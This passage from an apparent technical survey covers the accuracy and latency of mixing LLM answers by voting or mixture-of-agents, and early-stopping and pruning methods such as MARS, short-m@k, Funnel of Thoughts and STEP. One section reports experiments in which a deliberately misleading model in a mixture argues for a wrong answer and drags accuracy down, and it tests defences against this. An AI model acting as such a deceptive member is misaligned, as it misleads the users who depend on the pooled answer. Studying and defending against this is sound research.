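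Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer an explanation for such conflicting findings. Let M be the average quality of a mixed pool's answers, O the expected quality of its best answer, and μ the quality of the best model alone. A selector has skill 0 if it does no better than a random choice and 1 if it always finds the best answer. Mixing helps if the selector's skill exceeds

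s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

If the best model scores 80, the pool averages 70 and its best answer averages 90, the selector must achieve half the possible gain over a random choice to match the best model. The formula treats repeated samples from one model as equally good, which is a poor assumption for mathematics, where some are right and others wrong.

In an experiment on 42 tasks, judges preferred the answer selected from a pool of different models' answers to a single Claude Opus answer, with a win rate of 0.81. Selecting among three Opus answers gave a win rate of 0.51, and combining the mixed pool's answers into a new one gave 0.18. When the judges had no role in selecting the answers, the win rates shrank by 53% to 67%, although the order of the conditions stayed nearly the same. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the size of any benefit from mixing models.

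Combining different models may add little to a strong member. In Wu and colleagues' council of three recent models, the version with separate analysis and writing calls scored only 0.47 points higher than Claude Opus 5 alone (95% interval −0.69 to 1.61). The council and Opus each won on 49 of the 100 questions, with two ties. The council clearly beat its weaker members, by 6.2 points over GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.3 over Gemini 3.8 Flash.

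Picking the highest-scoring of the three candidates for each question, which requires already knowing the scores, would have averaged 72.35, less than two points above Claude's average. The council generated about 70,400 output tokens per question, nearly three times as many as Claude alone. Wu and colleagues did not test combining three Claude answers in the same way, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of extra attempts.

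### A member that misleads the others

A mixed pool also depends on the reliability of every member. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaEval, one deliberately misleading model cancelled the whole benefit of MoA. The damage was greater in a version of their reading-comprehension test that divided the passage among the proposers and showed none of it to the aggregator, Mixtral 8x22B. The aggregator scored 37.9% without help and 92.8% with honest models, which also had the right answer. Accuracy fell to 44.3% when one second-layer model argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

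Removing that model raised accuracy by 45 points, even though its part of the passage was also lost. When every proposer could read the whole passage, one such model did less harm, especially with a stronger aggregator. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 71.8% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama aggregator, but only from 99.0% to 91.8% with a 405-billion-parameter one. On AlpacaEval, larger aggregators were no more resistant than smaller ones.

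The researchers tried four defences on the divided passage. Three of them sort answers into two groups by similarity.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the aggregator which group each answer belongs to | 55% |
| Aggregate different subsets of the answers, then vote | 61% |
| Aggregate different subsets, then discard the smaller group of results | 80% |
| Discard the smaller group of original answers | 82% |

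The last defence was the most accurate and needed no extra calls to the aggregator. But in a mixed pool, it could discard a good model just because its answers look different. An operator should check how often it removes right answers when every member is honest before relying on it.

### Choosing the members

Since neither model descriptions nor the overlap between pairs reliably predicts the result, an operator has to test candidate pools on questions with known answers. A practical procedure is:

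1. Collect several hundred questions that resemble those users will ask, and set half of them aside.
2. On the first half, have each model answer every question several times, and record its average accuracy.
3. Combine repeated answers from the best model, using the vote or aggregator planned for the final system. This is the score that a mixture has to beat.
4. On the questions the best model gets wrong, count how often each other model is right and how often it gives the same wrong answer. Also record how often every model fails.
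5. Replace one of the best model's answers with one from the most promising alternative, keeping the total number of answers the same. Keep the change only if accuracy rises, and repeat until no replacement helps.
6. Compare the chosen mixture with the best model's repeated answers on the questions set aside at the start.

The last step matters because the best of many mixtures often scores well partly by luck. Suppose that, on 300 new questions, the mixture corrects 30 of the single model's errors but misses 14 questions that the single model got right. The net gain of 16 is more than twice the square root of 44 (30 plus 14), which is about 13, so it passes the rough test for luck described earlier. If the mixture corrected only 20 errors, the net gain would be six and the threshold about 12. The operator should then keep the single model, which is simpler to run.

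## What the slowest answer costs

A vote or an aggregator normally needs every answer before it can start, whichever models supply them. Rodionov and colleagues note that one slow agent keeps the others waiting and wastes compute. The user waits longer, finished traces leave hardware slots idle, and the system may generate tokens that can no longer change the result.

### The wait, the idle slots and the wasted tokens

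Suppose a system votes over eight traces, which it generates in parallel by adding one token to each at every step. Each trace has 5,000 tokens plus a random number of extra tokens, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 5,000, so the average trace has 10,000 tokens. Most traces have few extra tokens, but a few have very many.

An exponential distribution has a convenient property: while j traces are still running, the next one to finish takes another 5,000/j steps on average. The average wait for all eight is therefore

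5,000 + 5,000 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 18,600 steps.

The last trace runs alone for 5,000 of these steps, more than a quarter of the total. At 100 steps per second, the user waits 186 seconds for the vote, compared with 100 seconds for an average single trace.

Over 18,600 steps, eight slots could have produced about 148,700 tokens, but the eight traces together contain only 80,000 on average. If the server leaves the slots of finished traces empty, 46% of the slot time is idle. A busy server can use continuous batching to give those slots to other requests, which reduces the idle time to almost nothing, but the user still waits 18,600 steps. On a private machine with no other requests, the slots stay empty.

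Voting can waste tokens even when slots are refilled. If the first five traces to finish all agree, the other three cannot outvote them. Assuming a trace's length is unrelated to its answer, those three generate another 15,000 tokens on average and add about 9,200 steps to the wait. But if the first seven traces split four to three, the eighth is still needed because it could force a tie.

With the same distribution, the wait and the idle time grow with the number of traces.

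| Traces | Average wait, in steps | Slot time idle without refilling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 12,500 | 20% |
| 4 | 15,400 | 35% |
| 8 | 18,600 | 46% |
| 16 | 21,900 | 54% |
| 64 | 28,700 | 65% |

Waiting for 64 traces takes, on average, less than three times as long as waiting for one, but the risk of missing a deadline grows faster. If F(x) is the probability that one trace finishes within x steps, the probability that n independent traces all finish within x steps is F(x)ⁿ. When one trace in 20 misses a deadline, a vote that waits for all eight traces misses it 34% of the time, and a vote that waits for all 64 misses it 96% of the time.

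*ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures latency the same way, as the number of tokens on the longest path through a parallel system. Unlike a vote, a method that divides one solution among several threads can finish sooner than a single trace if the problem divides well.

### Waiting at every layer

Mixture-of-agents has to wait for the slowest call in each layer. The earlier arrangement has two layers of six models and a final call. If call lengths follow the same distribution as before, the slowest of six calls averages 17,250 steps, so the two layers average 34,500. The final call adds an average of 10,000, for a total of 44,500 steps. If every call had the average length, the total would be 30,000.

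A vote over 13 parallel traces would use the same number of calls as the mixture and take about 20,900 steps. The mixture takes more than twice as long because its layers run in sequence, and no model can start the second layer until the slowest model has finished the first.

Wang and colleagues estimated the latency of their mixture by finding the proposer call that used the most arithmetic operations in each layer and adding up those counts. Because they counted operations instead of seconds, their estimate leaves out network delays and queues on the server.

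Those delays can matter even when every answer is short. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, timed a tutoring system in which three agents respond in parallel and a fourth merges their responses. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. With ten simultaneous users on Google's standard service, each of the three agents took a median of 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the slowest of the three for each request took a median of 4.0 seconds.

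On a priority service that cost 1.8 times as much, the three agents had median times of 1.7 to 2.2 seconds, and the slowest answer of the three had a median of 2.4 seconds. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides conclude that an operator should aim to reduce variation in response time rather than the average. Their figures show a benefit from both, because the typical call was also about a third faster on the priority service. The gap between the services widened under load. With 40 users, the median time for a complete response was 9.3 seconds on the standard service and 3.9 seconds on the priority service.

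Some of the delay was predictable because the agent that had to read the lecture transcript was the slowest of the three in 50% to 54% of requests on every service. When the same agent is usually slowest, giving it less to read may help more than paying for faster hardware.

### The delay before the first word

A model that answers without reasoning first can show its text as it writes, so the user can start reading almost at once. In mixture-of-agents, only the last layer writes text for the user, who has to wait for the earlier layers to finish. If each answer has 500 tokens and every model writes 100 tokens per second, a single model finishes in five seconds and a three-layer mixture takes 15, while the delay before the first word grows from a fraction of a second to ten seconds.

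Reasoning models make the user wait even when only one is running, because they reason before they answer. With three layers of calls to Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, each with the 232-second delay mentioned earlier, the first word would take more than 11 minutes to appear, even if no call was slower than average.

Voting has a similar problem. A numerical answer is only a few tokens long, so its first and last tokens arrive at nearly the same time. The system could show the answer from the first trace to finish while the others run, but it would have to withdraw that answer if a different one won the vote.

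### Lengths of right and wrong traces

The example assumed that length has no connection with correctness. In real traces the connection is strong. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, sampled 32 traces per problem from six open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems, which gave 115,200 traces. (This is a different group from the one that tested agents with shared notes.)

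| Outcome | Share of traces | Average length in tokens | Attention cost relative to a right trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90.5% | 5,575 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer | 7.4% | 16,128 | 6.0 |
| No answer | 2.1% | 31,319 | 17.4 |

Attention arithmetic grows with the square of a trace's length, because the model weighs each new token against all the earlier ones. The figures in the table imply that traces with a wrong answer or no answer made up 9.5% of the total but used about 27% of the tokens and 47% of the attention arithmetic. The model's other arithmetic grows only in proportion to length, so these traces' share of the whole computation lies between about 27% and 47%.

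Park and colleagues also examined traces that repeated themselves and reached a wrong answer. Together with the traces that never answered, these used 42% of the attention arithmetic and produced 6% of the votes. Much of that work had little chance of helping, but an operator cannot tell in advance exactly which traces will end this way.

These averages combine easy and hard questions, which exaggerates the connection between length and error. Suppose every trace on an easy question takes 4,000 tokens and 95% are right, while every trace on a hard question takes 16,000 tokens and 40% are right. Length then can't help identify the right traces on either question. Yet if equal numbers of traces from each question are combined, right traces average about 7,600 tokens and wrong ones about 15,100.

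The mix of questions in the real data was also uneven. MATH-500 supplied 3,000 of the 3,600 model-problem pairs, and most of its problems are easy for these models, so a set with more contest problems would give different averages. To decide whether to wait for a straggler, an operator needs to compare traces of the same question.

### Short and long traces for the same question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 traces per question from four reasoning models and compared the accuracy of the shortest trace, a random one and the longest. The table gives the average accuracy and reasoning length, in tokens, over three mathematics contests.

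| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 670B | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

The shortest trace was more accurate than the longest in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, including four on GPQA-Diamond, but it did not always beat a random trace. QwQ-32B scored 66.7% on AIME 2025 with the shortest trace and 72.3% with a random one. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 36.7% on HMMT with the shortest trace and 38.3% with a random one. Each contest has 30 questions, so these gaps are about two questions and half a question, respectively.

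The longest of 20 traces had 30% to 71% more tokens than a random one, depending on the model. Without refilling, 23% to 42% of the slot time would have been idle. In the exponential example, the longest of 20 traces would be 130% longer than average, so the example overstates the problem for these models. But the actual delay was longer than the table shows, because Hassid and colleagues left out traces that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before the reasoning was finished.

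They also divided the questions into three equal groups by how often each model got them right. On mathematics, models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest group as on the easiest, but right traces were still shorter than wrong ones within each group. For the largest DeepSeek model on the hardest group, right traces averaged 23,000 tokens and wrong ones 31,700.

This pattern disappeared on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond. Correct traces were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the models and the same length for the fourth. This may be because errors there often come from a missing fact, and a model can get a fact wrong without searching for long.

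Long wrong traces on mathematics often contain many changes of direction. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a new attempt. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used them 95 times per right trace and 352 times per wrong one. Longer traces contain more of these words, but right traces usually had fewer even among traces of similar length, though the largest model was an exception on mathematics.

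Wrong traces can be only modestly longer than right ones. On one AIME 2025 problem, Liang and colleagues found that wrong traces from Qwen3-4B averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300. Cutting off every trace at 36,000 tokens would probably remove many right answers along with the wrong ones.

The longest trace is thus often the least useful vote, and it always delays the result most. But even the longest traces were right 29% to 59% of the time on the mathematics contests, so discarding them can lose a correct answer when the vote is close. Methods such as short-m@k, which votes over the first m traces to finish, make sense only if the saving outweighs that loss.

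### Problems that need a long trace

These results don't imply that forcing a model to reason briefly would improve its answers. The short traces in these experiments ended because the model had finished, whereas a length limit can cut off a trace before the model has done the necessary work.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies problems where that difference is decisive. In one, a model receives a scrambled list of connections that form two separate chains of points, and has to decide which of two points lies on the same chain as a given starting point. The natural method is to follow the chain one connection at a time.

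They analysed a simplified reasoner that can look up the neighbours of one point at each step. For chains of length L, it can always find the answer with L − 1 look-ups. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time. Voting cannot improve this, because the majority answer is also right only half the time.

A second problem replaces the chains with networks of several junctions, with a short and a long route from each to the next. A brief trace reaches the end only if it happens to choose enough short routes. Its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions, so the number of brief traces needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially. The proof covers a reasoner that can move only to neighbours of points it has already found.

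Small models trained from scratch behaved similarly. On networks with five junctions and some dead ends, a model trained to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, found a valid route every time, while a model trained only on the shortest routes never found one in the test. The second model's chance of making every turn correctly was about 1 in 768, so even a perfect checker would need hundreds of its traces to find a successful one.

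On a smaller network, three 32-billion-parameter models also needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than guessing. Adding votes made little difference until the traces reached that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that with long enough traces, more votes could become a better use of compute than more length. They limit their conclusions to this type of problem and say that the best balance between votes and length may vary by problem.

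These results are compatible with those of Hassid and colleagues. A problem may require a minimum amount of reasoning, and among traces that reach that minimum, the longer ones may still be less accurate. Comparing a trace with others for the same question is therefore a safer way to judge whether it is slow than setting a fixed limit.

### When the KV cache is full

The examples so far assume that all traces run at once and at a steady speed, but on a real server, memory can prevent this. Suppose an accelerator has room for 600,000 tokens of KV cache and starts 64 traces together, and the average trace needs 20,000 tokens. The memory fills when each trace reaches about 9,400 tokens, less than half of that average.

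The server then suspends some traces. It either moves their caches to slower memory or deletes them, and it resumes the traces when others finish and free space. If it deleted a cache, it has to process that trace's text again before generating the next token. A trace of ordinary length can become a straggler because the server suspended it.

Liang and colleagues measured this on a single accelerator with 96 gigabytes of memory. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, one trace took 145 seconds per problem and a vote over 64 traces took 1,430 seconds. For one of these problems, waiting accounted for about 40% of the latency and generating tokens for 59%. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT 2025, waiting took 1,526 seconds, more than half the time, and generation took 1,256.

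The length of the slowest trace explains only part of the tenfold increase for Qwen3-4B. Each trace was limited to about 65,000 tokens, which a trace running alone would generate in roughly seven minutes, but the vote took almost 24 minutes. Suspensions added some of the extra time. Each step also takes longer when many traces are running, because the accelerator has to read all their caches.

Adding traces slows the answer less when each trace is shorter. On GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-4B averaged 8,900 tokens per trace, going from one trace to 64 raised the time from 54 seconds to 252, less than a fivefold increase. In another test on one accelerator, Park and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 AIME problems, and the average time per problem rose from 138 seconds with one trace to 719 with 32. An operator should therefore measure the time for the planned number of traces instead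 of estimating it from the speed of one.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, measure the cost of a trace by both the memory it uses and the time it holds that memory. For a prompt of p tokens and an output of d tokens, they add up the size of the cache over all the steps:

c = pd + d²/2.

With a 200-token prompt, an output of 10,000 tokens uses 52 million units and one of 20,000 uses 204 million, almost four times as much. In the eight-trace example, the slowest trace generates 23% of the tokens but uses about 38% of the units. Ending one very long trace can therefore free a larger share of capacity than its share of the tokens.

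On a shared server, the parallel answers in a vote also compete for memory with other users' requests. Yang and colleagues ran two requests on one accelerator, each made up of several parallel tasks that all had to finish before the user got a result. When the server divided the memory equally, the requests took 210 seconds on average. When it first gave one request all the memory it needed, the average fell to 166 seconds, because that request finished sooner and the other finished no later.

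The order in which a server runs traces can therefore change how long a vote takes without changing any tokens. If the server splits its memory among many unfinished votes, each vote may have most of its answers ready but still be delayed by the last one.

### Agents that use tools

An agent can also become a straggler while its model is idle. Agents run programs, search the web and operate other software, and the model cannot continue until it receives the result. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten such applications and found that runs lasted from seconds to several hours, with a few very long ones.

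In five of the ten applications, tools and the environments they ran in took at least about as much time as the model. An agent operating a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop, and one doing machine-learning research spent 90% running experiments. Model calls also varied in duration, and one could take up to 30 times as long as another within a single run of a coding agent.

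Waiting for a tool can also tie up memory. Chang and colleagues found that the KV cache for one coding session could take up to 11 gigabytes. If the server keeps that cache on the accelerator while the tool runs, the waiting agent takes space from the others without producing any tokens.

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a small number of slow calls made up most of the total time spent on tools. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tool calls on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, took a median of 1.19 seconds, but 5% took about 70 seconds or more. If eight agents each make one BrowseComp call, there is a 34% chance that at least one call takes that long. If they each make ten, the chance is 98%.

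This calculation assumes that slow calls occur independently. If all eight agents need the same slow website, they may all be delayed and finish at about the same time. The user still waits a long time, but running eight agents instead of one adds less to the wait.

Tools took 16% to 37% of the total time on the three benchmarks in *SPORK*, and 13% to 48% in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026). When tools take 48% of the time, doubling the speed of everything else shortens a run by only 26%. A faster model therefore does little to help when the slowest agent is waiting for a search or a test to finish.

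These studies measured individual agents, so they do not show how long a vote among several would take. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) is closer to that case, although its agents divided up a coding job instead of competing to answer one question. In one run, the main agent assumed that its sub-agents could take two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. The study also describes a main agent that had a finished piece of work near its deadline but, instead of submitting it, began a ten-minute wait for a sub-agent that was still running.

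## Stopping a vote before every answer is finished

As traces finish, a system can check whether the remaining votes could still change the result, and stop if they can't. It can also stop sooner and accept a small risk that the result would have changed. A third option is pruning, which ends individual traces that look unlikely to help while the others continue.

### An unbeatable lead

Suppose a system starts 32 traces in parallel. After 24 have finished, answer A has 14 votes, B has five, five other answers have one each, and eight traces are still running. Even if all eight gave B, B would have only 13 votes. A is therefore certain to win, so the system can return it at once and cancel the remaining traces.

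In general, the software can stop when

v₁ − v₂ > r,

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two leading answers and r is the number of traces still running. If the two sides are equal, the runner-up could still force a tie. The leader does not need more than half of all the votes. In the example, a system that waited for A to reach 17 votes would need three more traces to end in A. In a weighted vote, r becomes the largest total weight that the running traces could have, so the rule needs an upper limit on each weight.

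The earlier example gave each trace 5,000 tokens plus a random number averaging another 5,000. On average, 32 such traces take 25,300 steps to finish and generate 320,000 tokens. Stopping after the 24th finishes cuts the wait by more than half, to 11,700 steps, but cuts the tokens by only an eighth, to 280,000.

The vote can stop sooner when the traces agree. If they all give the same answer, a vote over 32 traces can stop after 17. If two answers stay close, the vote has to wait for nearly all the traces, so the rule helps least on difficult questions, which also tend to have the longest traces.

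Stopping early does not change which answer wins, but it leaves the final vote share uncertain. A has 58% of the first 24 votes, but its share of all 32 could be anywhere from 44% to 69%. A system that sends a question to a person when no answer reaches half of the votes would need to wait for more traces to finish.

### Stopping when the lead is probably safe

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, the method that Blend-ASC later built on. It generates one trace at a time and applies the probability test described earlier. If p is the runner-up's share of the probability that the two leading answers have between them, the software calculates

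P(leader is ahead) = ∫₀^½ p^v₂ (1 − p)^v₁ dp / ∫₀¹ p^v₂ (1 − p)^v₁ dp.

With a threshold of 95%, the vote can stop once the first four answers match. If one trace has given a different answer, the leader needs six votes, and if two have given the same rival answer, it needs eight. Unlike the Martingale Majority Certificate, this rule does not correct for repeated checks, so its true risk of stopping on the wrong leader can exceed 5%.

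Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems with three models of the time. It reduced the number of traces by a factor of 3.3 on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. With a limit of 40 traces on the reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 used 10.0 on average and the weaker Vicuna-13B used 21.7.

The token savings come with a longer wait, because each trace starts only after the previous one has ended. In the eight-trace example, four matching traces generated in turn would use 40,000 tokens instead of 80,000 but take 40,000 steps instead of 18,600.

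*Slim-SC* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for a similar method, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which generates traces in batches and stops when the answers in a batch agree. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA-Diamond, the method used 38% fewer tokens than a plain vote but took 876 seconds per question instead of 536. On AQuA, whose algebra problems are much easier for this model, it took 51 seconds, compared with 61 for the plain vote.

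A compromise is to start four traces in parallel and start four more only if the first four disagree. If the first four agree on 70% of questions, the eight-trace example would average 52,000 tokens and about 20,000 steps. That is 35% fewer tokens than a full vote, with a wait about 8% longer. The method saves fewer tokens if users ask harder questions and the first four traces agree less often.

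### Asking running traces for their answers

The rules so far count only finished traces. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts the answers that running traces would give if they had to stop immediately. Every 2,048 tokens, the software copies each running trace and adds an instruction to the copy to answer immediately. It records the answer and discards the copy, while the original trace continues.

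MARS estimates the probability that a running trace will change its answer. It first completes 16 warm-up traces for the same question and fits a simple statistical model to them. The model uses five facts about a trace: its length, the confidence of its current answer, whether that confidence is rising, how often the answer has changed and how long it has stayed the same.

MARS then assumes the worst case, in which any trace that abandons the leader or a third answer moves to the rival. A trace that leaves the leader reduces the leader's margin by two votes, because the leader loses one and the rival gains one. A trace that leaves a third answer reduces the margin by one, and a trace that leaves the rival increases it by one. MARS multiplies each amount by the probability that the trace will change its answer, then adds the results to get the expected loss. It stops the vote when the leader's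 margin over every rival, including an answer that no trace has yet given, is at least as large as the expected loss.

Suppose A has 60 of 100 votes, B has 25 and other answers share 15. Half of the traces are still running, of which 30 support A, 10 support B and 10 support other answers. If each has a 20% chance of changing, A's expected loss against B is

30 × 0.2 × 2 + 10 × 0.2 × 1 − 10 × 0.2 × 1 = 12 votes.

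A leads B by 35, so the system stops the vote. If each trace had a 60% chance of changing, the expected loss would be 36, which is more than the lead, and the vote would continue.

The expected loss leaves no room for bad luck. For a guarantee that the chance of returning a different answer from the full vote is at most δ, MARS requires an extra margin of

√( 2r ln(N/δ) ),

where r is the number of running traces and N is the total. In the example, with δ at 5%, this adds almost 28 votes. A would need a lead of about 40, so the system would continue even if each trace had only a 20% chance of changing. The guarantee also assumes that the traces change independently and that the estimated probabilities are exactly right.

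The version Chen and colleagues tested omits this extra margin. It also treats each changed vote as less damaging when changed votes seem likely, based on the warm-up traces, to spread among many answers. They simulated votes over 512 traces from stored text, using three models and three mathematics contests. MARS used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than a full vote, and accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.8 points. When they applied it to votes that already used DeepConf's filtering, it saved a further 14% to 29%.

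They did not measure latency. If the 16 warm-up traces run first, the other traces for each question cannot start until the slowest of the 16 finishes. If they all run together, the rule cannot apply until all 16 have finished. The token figures also leave out the requests for early answers, which can add up to about 2%. Voting over 256 traces is simpler and halves the tokens at this scale, so an operator should check whether it is accurate enough before adding MARS.

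The pessimism is useful because an early lead can be stable and wrong. On one HMMT problem, 89% of traces initially gave the same wrong answer, and the right answer took the lead only later. Chen and colleagues also tested Parallel-Probe, a method that stops when the leading answer stays the same for several checks and prunes traces that disagree with it. When they required three unchanged checks, accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT fell from 70.0% to 34.6%. When they required 14, as in the original method, accuracy held up but the saving was at most 4%. They spaced their checks about four times as far apart as the original method does, so neither setting reproduces it exactly.

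### Voting among the first to finish

A system can wait for a fixed number of answers, without estimating probabilities or querying unfinished traces. Hassid and colleagues proposed short-m@k, which starts k traces, cancels the rest once m have finished, and votes among those m. If answers tie, the one with the shortest trace wins. With m = 3, the first answer therefore wins unless the second and third agree on a different one.

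In the eight-trace example, the third trace finishes after an average of

5,000 + 5,000 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6) ≈ 7,200 steps.

The five cancelled traces would each have generated another 5,000 tokens on average, so the total falls from 80,000 to 55,000. The table compares this with other choices, using the same distribution of lengths.

| Answers counted | Average wait, in steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
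| All 3 of 3 | 14,200 | 30,000 |
| First of 8 | 5,600 | 45,000 |
| First 3 of 8 | 7,200 | 55,000 |
| First 5 of 8 | 9,400 | 65,000 |
| All 8 of 8 | 18,600 | 80,000 |
| First 3 of 16 | 6,000 | 95,000 |

Starting eight traces and taking the first three to finish halves the wait compared with starting only three, but uses 25,000 more tokens. Starting 16 saves only another 1,200 steps and uses 40,000 more tokens, so there is little reason to start a very large number of traces.

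Hassid and colleagues tested the method on three mathematics contests with up to ten traces per question. Taking the first answer beat a full vote when there were few traces, but the full vote did better in three of the four models when there were more. Taking the first three answers was more accurate than a full vote for nearly all models and numbers of traces. With five traces from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was also 33% faster. With five traces from the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the first answer arrived in almost half the time of the full vote and was about 1.5 points more accurate. These timings assume that all the traces can run in parallel.

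The gain in accuracy depends on correct traces being shorter than wrong ones, which was usually true in these contests but not on the hardest GPQA questions. Some mistakes also make a trace shorter. In the earlier problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, a trace that adds 333 and 200 can finish before one that also subtracts the 66 numbers counted twice. Most of the first answers may then be 533, even if most traces would eventually reach 467.

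Suppose a question has two possible answers and only 40% of the traces that finish early are right. A vote among the first three is then right 35% of the time, however accurate the later traces are. An operator can test for this on questions with known answers by comparing a vote over the first three traces with a vote over three chosen at random. If the first three do worse, stopping early favours quick wrong answers on that kind of question.

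First Finish Search, another 2025 method, returns the first completed answer, which Hassid and colleagues treat as the case m = 1. SART, a system for serving reasoning models, also starts more traces than it needs and stops when enough have finished. It prunes low-quality traces while they are running to free memory for other requests.

### Funnel of Thoughts: pruning by words of hesitation

Funnel of Thoughts keeps the answers of traces that finish early and prunes some of those still running. The version that Park and colleagues recommend works as follows:

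1. The system starts 32 traces in parallel.
2. When the running traces reach 6,000 tokens, the software looks for any that have written a final answer. It saves those answers for the vote and ends those traces.
3. In every other trace, it counts 21 words and phrases that suggest hesitation, such as "Wait", "actually" and "perhaps", and divides the count by the length of the text.
4. It keeps the two-thirds of these traces with the lowest counts for their length and ends the rest.
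5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 at 10,000 and 14,000 tokens, always keeping at least two traces if that many are still running.
6. The remaining traces run to the end, and their answers join the saved ones in an ordinary vote.

Suppose 14 of 32 traces have answered by the first checkpoint, and the software keeps 12 of the other 18 running. Four of those answer by the second checkpoint, and it keeps five of the remaining eight. Two more answer by the third, and it keeps two of the last three. The final vote then includes 22 answers, although only two traces ran past 14,000 tokens. If the software didn't save finished answers, it would have to keep many more traces running to get as many votes.

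The hesitation words appeared 3.5 times per 1,000 characters in correct traces and 6.1 times in wrong ones. The tenth of traces with the lowest rate of these words were correct 97% of the time, compared with 66% for the tenth with the highest rate. Park and colleagues found that the words mostly predict how long a trace will become and add little to predicting correctness once its final length is known. They are still useful because the software can count them while the trace is running.

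The reported savings come from two tests. The first replayed the stored mathematics traces described earlier, which cover 3,600 combinations of model and problem. The method and a full vote over 32 traces were both right or both wrong in 3,580 of them. Of the other 20, the method got 12 right and the full vote got eight right. The method cut total computation by 28.8%.

The second was the live test mentioned earlier, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30 AIME problems. The method used 56.1% less attention computation and took 37.6% less time, about 450 seconds per problem instead of 720. It solved 24 problems, compared with 23 for the full vote.

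The match in 3,580 cases is limited evidence for the method. In 3,297 of the 3,600 cases, more than half of the traces were right, so almost any reasonable method would return the right answer. The AIME results are stronger evidence. Over the two AIME contests and all six models, the method and the full vote both averaged 75.0%, although individual results differed by up to 6.7 points, or two problems.

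The hesitation words may matter less than the rest of the procedure. When Park and colleagues kept the finished answers and pruned the others at random, accuracy averaged 94.38%, compared with 94.47% for pruning by hesitation and 94.36% for the full vote. The two pruning methods produced almost the same saving. When they did not keep finished answers, random pruning scored 93.94% and hesitation pruning 94.61%. An operator who cannot identify suitable hesitation words in another language could therefore start by keeping finished answers and pruning the rest at random.

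The method worked best with 24 or more traces. It made almost no difference with 16 and slightly lowered accuracy with eight. It also suits a vote better than a search for one working program, because when software can check every program, pruning may remove the only trace that would have worked. On a set of programming problems, pruning lowered the share for which at least one remaining program passed all the tests from 66.9% to 64.1%.

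Choosing how many traces to generate saves more computation than stopping them early with Funnel of Thoughts. Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency, which generates fewer traces for questions predicted to be easy, matched the full vote's accuracy in the same replayed tests and cut total computation by 69.4%. The gap was smaller on the AIME problems, where it saved 54.4% and Funnel of Thoughts saved 44.0%. Combining the two saved 75.7% on AIME but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Funnel of Thoughts is more useful when all the traces have already started and the user is waiting.

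### STEP: pruning when memory fills

Pruning at fixed checkpoints can end traces that are causing no delay, or leave too many running when the KV cache is full. STEP, designed by Liang and colleagues, prunes only when the accelerator runs out of memory. It then ends the lowest-scoring trace and frees its cache, so the server never has to suspend a trace and resume it later.

The small two-layer network mentioned earlier computes the score. At the end of each paragraph, it takes the list of numbers from the language model's last layer and estimates the probability that the trace will reach the right answer. A trace's score is the average of these estimates so far, and the same scores serve as weights in the final vote.

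Liang and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong traces from each language model on old HMMT problems. They gave every paragraph the same label, right or wrong, as the trace it came from. These labels are crude because a wrong trace can contain many correct steps, but no one has to check each step separately. The network adds less than a millionth to the computation for each step.

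The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, with up to 64 traces per problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 81.3% | 22,700 | 145 |
| Plain vote | 86.7% | 1,454,300 | 1,430 |
| DeepConf | 90.0% | 841,500 | 933 |
| STEP | 88.3% | 1,131,500 | 675 |

STEP generated 34% more tokens than DeepConf but took 28% less time. DeepConf was slightly more accurate in this comparison, though STEP was more accurate in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

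Liang and colleagues also recorded how long an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model spent generating text on HMMT 2025 and how long it spent waiting for memory. Slim-SC prunes similar traces.

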